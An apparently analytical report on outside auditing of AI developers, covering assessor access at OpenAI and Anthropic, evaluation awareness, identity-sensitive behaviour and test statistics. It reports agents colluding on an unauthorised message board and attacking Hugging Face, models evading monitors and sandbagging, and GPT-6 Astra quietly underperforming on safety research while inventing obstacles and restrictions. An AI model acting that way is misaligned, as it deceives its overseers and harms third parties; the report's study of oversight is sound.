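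The researchers also arranged secret back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit 29% of the time, and many of their readings were just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors under the old system understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the new system reduced that error by 50% to 70%.

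Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the conditions auditors worked under, not from better auditors.

Actual pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the other plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. This fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

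Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor paid from a central pool might still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and repeating the readings would do less if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. They also have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

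### Which remedies could carry over to AI

Random assignment and central payment could work for hiring software with few changes. New York could charge employers or vendors a fee, pay auditors from the proceeds and decide who audits which tool. The city would need enough competent auditors. The Gujarat experiment used 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors in New York, three of which had produced more than half of the reports. The shortage would be worse for tests that need rare expertise, such as whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon.

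Back-checks would also work for impact ratios, since a second auditor with the same records should get the same numbers. Some published tables contain selection rates that don't match the counts of applicants and selections beside them, and a back-check would catch such errors. A back-check couldn't recover the race or sex of applicants who never reported them.

More accurate audits might still change little in New York. In Gujarat, a regulator punished plants that exceeded legal pollution limits, but Local Law 144 would not penalize an employer for leaving a tool unchanged after an audit accurately measured its ratio at 0.60. The employer would still have to worry about discrimination suits, and that concern may lead it to withhold the audit under the present law.

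Most claims about AI safety are hard to check mainly because nobody has agreed on a quantity to re-measure. The engineers in Gujarat tested for the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same methods, so large, repeated differences pointed to a bad auditor. Two competent teams testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous help may choose different questions, spend different amounts of time on them and disagree about which answers count as dangerous. If one team reports harmful answers 2% of the time and the other 15%, a regulator can't assume the first team was lenient or careless.

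A regulator could get closer to the Gujarat system by fixing the questions, the number of attempts and the scoring rules, and by keeping an unchanged copy of the model for a second team to test. It could then cut the pay of auditors who misreport the score. But a score that two teams can reproduce may still be a poor measure of danger, just as an accurate impact ratio doesn't show whether a hiring tool picks employees any better than a lottery would.

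## Outside assessors inside OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers

Until recently, AI developers usually brought in outside assessors after most of a model's training and shortly before its release, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Assessors who arrive that late can miss bad behaviour that appeared during training, and they see little of how the developer's staff use the model before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) still described outside assessments as confirming the company's safety claims or adding evidence to them.

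In 2026, several developers let assessors work with unreleased models and internal records, sometimes on the company's premises. The arrangements differ in what assessors can investigate, see and publish, and in how much they depend on the company.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. In February and March 2026 it examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, and whether those agents might act against the companies. METR published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

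Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

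None of the four companies had the right to approve the report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. But each company decided which of its non-public information the report could include, and METR acknowledges other limits.

Before approving the use of its information, any company could leave the pilot without the public learning that it had taken part. The four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether another joined and left because it disliked what METR was finding.

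Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits this was a subjective judgement. It did not note the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims.

METR also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It said that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced such decisions, although any careful author would drop weak claims anyway. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies as well, so the report is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the industry has a problem than to a customer or regulator who wants to know which company has the worst one.

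### Six days with the Hugging Face evidence

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let three outsiders examine the evidence. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, was on contract with METR. They spent two days at OpenAI between 29 and 31 July and returned at its invitation on 5–6 and 15–16 August, for a total of six days.

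The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a broader search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board. They also had a copy of the board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

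The assessors used the two sets of records to check whether OpenAI had given them most of the relevant transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, and the agents might have altered some of them, which weakens the check. It is still better evidence than the company's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

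The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the board, though they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored, rather than steal the answers.

Three people could not read all this in six days, because a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and these agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A third described an attacking agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

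GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, supplying about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but said they might have missed some. They spot-checked what they could and argued that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. That is probably right, but some of their findings still depend on a model that there is an obvious reason to distrust.

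OpenAI set the report's scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July. That scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. The report is therefore of limited use in judging California's allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They wrote that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they were aware that it might discourage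 developers from inviting outsiders in after a future incident.

In a separate exercise that summer, METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would bring in such evaluators and give them "employee-like access". Ordinary employees can look through internal documents, question colleagues on other teams and follow up unexpected answers, so the pledge suggested much more than a visit with a fixed list of questions.

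On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It has four layers:

- controls on the company's models during training and use, including measures to stop them from hacking into other systems
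- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from both and oversees repairs

The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

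An audit compares something with stated criteria, but the companies have promised to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Hiring them early could be useful if they help expose gaps in the standards. But an auditor who helps write a company's standards is less independent when judging them later. The companies have also set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors, but the accord does leave these questions open. A company could hire a firm that had designed its controls, ask it a narrow question and publish a favourable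 answer.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work would support its commitments under the accord. The agreements cover different subjects, and most are narrow.

| Assessor | What it examines | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
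| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods only; OpenAI decides which staff Apollo may interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | One run only; a second assessment, of monitoring, is only provisionally agreed |
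| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how to correct faults | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

METR can choose its own priorities within the selected training run. It can query versions of the model saved at different stages, read records of what the model did, and run experiments to bring out bad behaviour. This should let it look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted to survey misalignment broadly. A careful study of one run cannot show whether the company's other models have the same problems.

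Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests more than the models themselves. This could be valuable because a model can pass a test that leaves out the behaviour that matters. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would look at how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a firm that helps engineers correct their models during training would partly be assessing its own work if it later judged the safety of those models.

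Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Favourable reports from all four would therefore not settle that question, which is central to both California's lawsuit and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo's agreement is the one for which the public has the most detail. Apollo, which has tested OpenAI's models for deceptive behaviour before, plans to send six people for four months to assess four claims:

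1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

All four claims are specific enough for evidence to contradict them, which makes them better than most public statements about safety. A single clear case of subversion by a model in internal use would refute the third. Confirming it is much harder, because Apollo would need a nearly complete record of internal use. Examples that OpenAI's monitors flagged would not be enough, since they would leave out whatever the monitors missed. The fourth claim concerns this possibility, so Apollo cannot assume the monitors are reliable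 when it assesses the third.

Apollo will get relevant code and training data, as well as reinforcement learning results with the available reasoning and rewards. It will also be able to query intermediate versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI may not withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may struggle to enforce this rule, because it will not always be able to tell whether a stated security concern is the real reason.

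OpenAI chooses which employees may talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo will keep a record of formal conversations and will work on OpenAI's equipment. Companies have good reasons to limit who discusses trade secrets with visitors, but an employee who thinks managers are hiding something is unlikely to want those managers to arrange the meeting. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover what employees tell outside assessors.

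Apollo will publish two reports, the first on training incentives and the second on the other claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Apollo also cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can report the shutdown, subject to redaction, if it finds the gap in the logs. If there are no logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account.

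OpenAI can defend this rule by pointing out that an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story. A formal attestation is also harder to disown than a remark in an interview, and a false one about catastrophic risk might expose OpenAI to a penalty under SB 53. But interviews are most valuable when they contradict the company's official account, and OpenAI would be least willing to confirm those statements. Apollo can at least tell the public that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would learn that there was a disagreement, though perhaps not what it was about.

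### Whether this is employee-like access

OpenAI's critics argue that outside assessors don't have enough access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they have overlooked. Apollo itself has said that a fully independent assessment would need the same access as an employee, with all the relevant data and records, even if the developer wanted to hide unfavourable information.

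Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams, and that it has set different terms for each assessor. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI in a separate matter. Its description of the assessors' access matches what OpenAI and the assessors have published.

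Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang had argued inside the company for more outside scrutiny, and Korbak had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni recalled watching assessors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and getting no good answer. The three say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

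According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. It suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher, and Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and former employees in a dispute with the company are not neutral witnesses. Their objection to the agreements doesn't depend on how the dispute ends, because the restrictions are public. The dismissals may also affect the assessments. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and if so, approved interviewees may say less than the agreement allows.

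OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These points are a fair defence of a pilot, but they don't show that assessors have the same kind of access as employees. Few employees need the company's permission each time they talk to a colleague in another team.

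By early December, Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised and had interpreted the audit's entire scope as part of one model's training. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

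If Meinke is right, Apollo could say something about the first claim but very little about the third, because records of a training run don't show what models did when employees used them. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would embarrass OpenAI, so the possibility gives Apollo some bargaining power, but only because Apollo's agreement lets it discuss the limits of its work in public.

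### What Anthropic has arranged

Anthropic announced its own programme on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The six do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the models' internal design).

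METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. The company can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open in the final negotiations.

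METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Assessors in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is in the early stages of a partnership with Anthropic.

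Only one outside assessor at Anthropic has "employee-level access". A favourable review from SecureBio would deserve less weight than one from METR, even if both were equally competent, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable SecureBio review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review.

On paper, METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better than Apollo's at OpenAI. METR has broad access to internal systems, can talk to staff more freely and can examine the company's practices as well as its models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR also said its report would describe the scope, access and other limits of the work. But most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from Anthropic's announcement. METR's account of how they worked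 in practice will be better evidence, especially if it covers whether Anthropic refused or delayed requests.

The exclusion of model architecture may prove important. Assessors rely heavily on models' written reasoning, and the researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned that new designs could let models do more of their thinking without writing it down. An assessor who cannot examine the design would have to infer such a change from the model's behaviour and transcripts. Anthropic says it excluded architecture because the details are likely to leak. This is a real concern, since a competitor could copy a valuable design from a short description.

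### The AI Assurance Levels

To compare arrangements like these, Brundage and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. Miles Brundage formerly led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute launched in January 2026 to promote audits of frontier AI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the company is, so a thorough AAL-3 audit could find that a developer was dangerously careless.

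An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company, much like the better outside evaluations that developers already used. AAL-2 and AAL-3 audits each involve more time and access than the level below, cover more of the organisation, and rely less on the company's word. AAL-4 verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Governments might need that much confidence before relying on an audit to enforce a treaty.

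The investigation of the Hugging Face attack fits AAL-1 because it lasted six days and OpenAI defined the period and supplied the data. The Frontier Risk Report is harder to classify. METR looked at whole companies, as the higher levels require, but each company chose what to disclose and could withdraw at any time, so the level of assurance is still close to AAL-1.

Apollo's agreement has some features of AAL-2, particularly its four-month length and its access to training records. But if its scope turns out to be one training run, it would be a deep AAL-1 audit. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, because it covers the company's practices and gives assessors some freedom to follow their own leads. None of these arrangements approaches AAL-4. A developer that wanted to deceive its assessors could keep the relevant records in a category it was allowed to withhold, or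 discuss the matter somewhere the assessors couldn't access.

These placements are approximate because nobody has certified the arrangements against the scale and their full terms are not public. An arrangement can also be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, Apollo may eventually understand OpenAI's training incentives better than METR understands Anthropic's, even though METR can see more of Anthropic than Apollo can see of OpenAI.

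### Independence, money and staff

Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike banks, which cannot choose their regulator or remove its examiners, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors, and no law requires either company to renew an agreement.

METR's funding gives it some protection. According to its list of updates, METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The $400,000 of free model use at OpenAI was worth less than 1% of that. Anthropic's conditions bar evaluators from owning its shares or receiving its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR is therefore much less exposed than the pollution auditors in Gujarat, who depended on fees from the factories they inspected.

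METR still depends on the companies for access. Even a well-funded non-profit cannot do this work if developers refuse to admit it, and METR has acknowledged in both of its reports that the need for good relationships affected its judgement. One could defend its restraint by arguing that the public learns more from a mild report based on internal evidence than from a harsh one based on guesses. This argument is persuasive while access is voluntary, but would be much less so if a law required developers to admit assessors, because METR could then publish a harsh report without worrying about losing access.

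Cultural capture is harder to detect. In the study of financial regulation, the term refers to examiners gradually adopting the outlook of the firms they examine, without any bribe or threat. Six people who share offices, tools and lunch with Anthropic's safety staff may come to find the company's explanations more reasonable than a stranger would. They may also have known some of those staff for years, because the field is small and people move between organizations. METR, for example, has since hired Greenblatt.

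Keeping assessors at a distance has drawbacks too. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, which helped them understand how the company had assembled the data. Rotating the assessors would limit capture, but it would also mean losing people who had learned how the company works. Another option is to have a second team repeat part of the work, as in the Gujarat back-checks. OpenAI may have made this possible by accident, since METR and Apollo both seem to have access to its largest reinforcement learning run. If their conclusions about it were very different, readers would have reason to ask why.

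The shortage of qualified people affects every other part of outside assessment. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to find real problems only in the areas they reach. That is a good reason not to take a lack of findings in other areas as reassurance, though it doesn't make the findings they do produce less valuable.

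METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, tests models before release, and has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. All six signatories of the accord are due to hire an auditor by the end of December, and there may not be enough experienced teams. The scarcity should in principle help assessors demand better terms, but the accord doesn't define a qualified auditor, so a company that finds METR or Apollo too demanding could hire an ordinary assurance firm. Such a firm may be good at checking records and management controls, but it would need other experts to judge whether a model was hiding its intentions.

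Assessors will probably also use AI agents for more of the reading, as Wijk and colleagues did. Agents can search records too long for any human team to finish, and people could check a larger share of the agents' work if they had more than six days. Assessors would still need a way to tell whether the agents were reliable and honest, and for now they often have to use agents supplied by the company they are investigating.

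## Behavioural tests on models that can tell they are being tested

Much of what outside assessors know about AI models comes from behavioural tests, in which they give a model a task and record what it does. When a model passes, its developer usually wants people to conclude that it will behave well for customers too. How well the result supports that conclusion depends partly on how many trials the testers ran and partly on whether the model behaves the same way outside the test.

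### What a clean run of trials can show

If a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make that result less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

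After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in ten million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 trials can't show that. To get the upper bound down to one in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials.

This calculation assumes the trials are independent. Suppose testers write ten scenarios and run each one 100 times. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 1,000 runs provide only as much information as ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%. Real models vary somewhat from run to run, so the right figure would usually lie between 0.3% and 26%.

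The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Testers may choose unusual tasks or test the model without the product's filters, and the model may notice that it is in a test. Extra trials don't help with any of these problems, because they only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

OpenAI encountered both problems in a test described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It took the hardest problems from the hacking benchmark ExploitGym and planted a honeypot, an easier route to the answer through systems the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while GPT-6 Astra never attacked it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of such results. The test uses only two planted services, so even many repeats give limited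 evidence about other tasks.

Sometimes readers can't calculate a margin of error. Two Stanford researchers complained that the same card gave almost no details of an internal test for false statements, not even the number of questions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026).

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In 2025, researchers from Apollo and the MATS research programme studied it using 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that leading models were good at telling tests from real conversations.

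Assessors often measure this awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought. Apollo had three days to test a nearly finished version of GPT-6 Astra, which mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. At a slightly lower setting the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm of false data. The 3/n rule puts the failure rate with that prompt below 0.015%. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, given its awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

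GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the passages from OpenAI's system card in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. On OpenAI's main biology tests, its scores fell slightly or barely improved, but one outside evaluator found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some tests and was "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly. The evaluators may instead have measured different skills, and OpenAI's scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the model was sandbagging.

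A model can notice a test without changing its behaviour. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, it told the model that high scores might block its release or lead to some of its abilities being removed. The chain of thought showed at least moderate signs of awareness in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples, but the model still answered the questions correctly.

Knowing that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking contests with an internet connection that seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went outside the contest and attacked targets on the simulated internet, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions more clearly put the internet off limits, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often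 considered whether the environment was fake, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew nobody would be hurt, the result would be weaker evidence of real danger. AISI did not assume that this was why it attacked, because in real incidents other companies' models had taken forbidden actions after wrongly concluding that parts of their environment were simulated.

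The same uncertainty affects the honeypot test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, questions the result because of Astra's evaluation awareness. OpenAI says Astra's comments in that test were mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible, while Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot worked. Sol attacked anyway, so awareness doesn't guarantee good behaviour. But a model that suspects its task is intentionally impossible has some reason to think someone is watching.

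These rates include only cases where models write that they are aware of being tested. Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, points out that Astra reveals less in its chain of thought than earlier models did, so its true rate of awareness may be higher than the measured one.

### Changing who seems to be asking

In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published *User awareness in frontier models* with Transluce, the lab that has since agreed to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. They measured how models respond to one clue, the user's identity. Most of the experiments used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which shows the model the logged-in user's e-mail address. The researchers changed the address and added a short memory file with a name and a professional background, but kept the tasks the same.

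They created 280 identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI
- invented members of the general public

For each identity, Claude completed about 100 items on each of four tasks. It chose actions in ethical dilemmas and said how confident it was that it would act that way. It also estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded an assistant's answers, and responded to requests that might be harmful. None of the answers should have depended on who was asking.

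On average, Claude's confidence in its own choices was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known people in AI than with the general public. Its estimates of solving hard problems were 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 lower on a ten-point scale. With invented people who had the same employers, the shifts were in the same direction but smaller. All these average differences are small, but too consistent to be chance.

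Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its choices fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI companies, Claude's suspicion rose by 14 points. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but had the five largest overall effects. The study found no sign that any of these people had sought special treatment.

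Differences this large matter more than the statistical uncertainty that remains after 1,000 clean trials. A well-known assessor who logs in under their own name might accurately measure how the model treats well-known assessors but learn less about how it treats everyone else. An assessor who uses an invented name can miss behaviour that appears only with real, important people.

Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Confidence was lower for Askell in 22 of the models, and statistically significantly so in 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their visible reasoning, in 64% of cases for GLM-4.6 and 30% for Claude Opus 4.5. The rate was below 2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, although their behaviour still changed significantly. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models,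 at 63%. Switching off reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5 left most of the effect in place, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought could easily miss it.

The study probably overstates how much identity matters across all tasks, because the researchers ran a pilot and expanded only the tasks that showed an effect. They dropped several tasks with more objective answers, such as judging whether a transcript contained cheating. A model's prediction of its own behaviour is also different from the behaviour itself. A model that recognises a famous researcher hasn't necessarily recognised a test, though the researcher's identity could be one of the clues.

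Testers can't easily correct for the effect either. When the researchers repeated most of the study on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest shift and Askell came 45th.

### Worse work on safety research

GPT-6 Astra also behaved differently depending on the apparent purpose of its work. From 20 August 2026, two weeks before the model's release, OpenAI researchers noticed that when they used it for safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

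OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

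OpenAI tried to explain the gap by removing runs in stages:

| Runs included | Gap in completed items (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The last row suggests that ethical doubt is linked to the poor work, but it doesn't prove that doubt caused it. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which also fits OpenAI's simplest explanation, that Astra is overcautious about work that looks dangerous, as some of this work did (training models to evade monitors, for example). OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research or hiding its abilities, though it could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

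The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that one of the automatic graders used at that stage sometimes gave quiet underperformance a higher score than open refusal or full effort. It also found a set of training examples that made the model more likely to invent restrictions. Subtracting that dataset's effect from the finished model's weights closed the gap, but developers don't normally train models this way. Further experiments did not show that the dataset alone was responsible. The grader and the dataset are therefore possible causes, but OpenAI has not confirmed either.

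In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. OpenAI says the true rate for safety requests may be higher, because most of the gap in its experiment remained when the model's reasoning showed no such decision. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes the AI researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that an aligned model would have said it didn't want to help.

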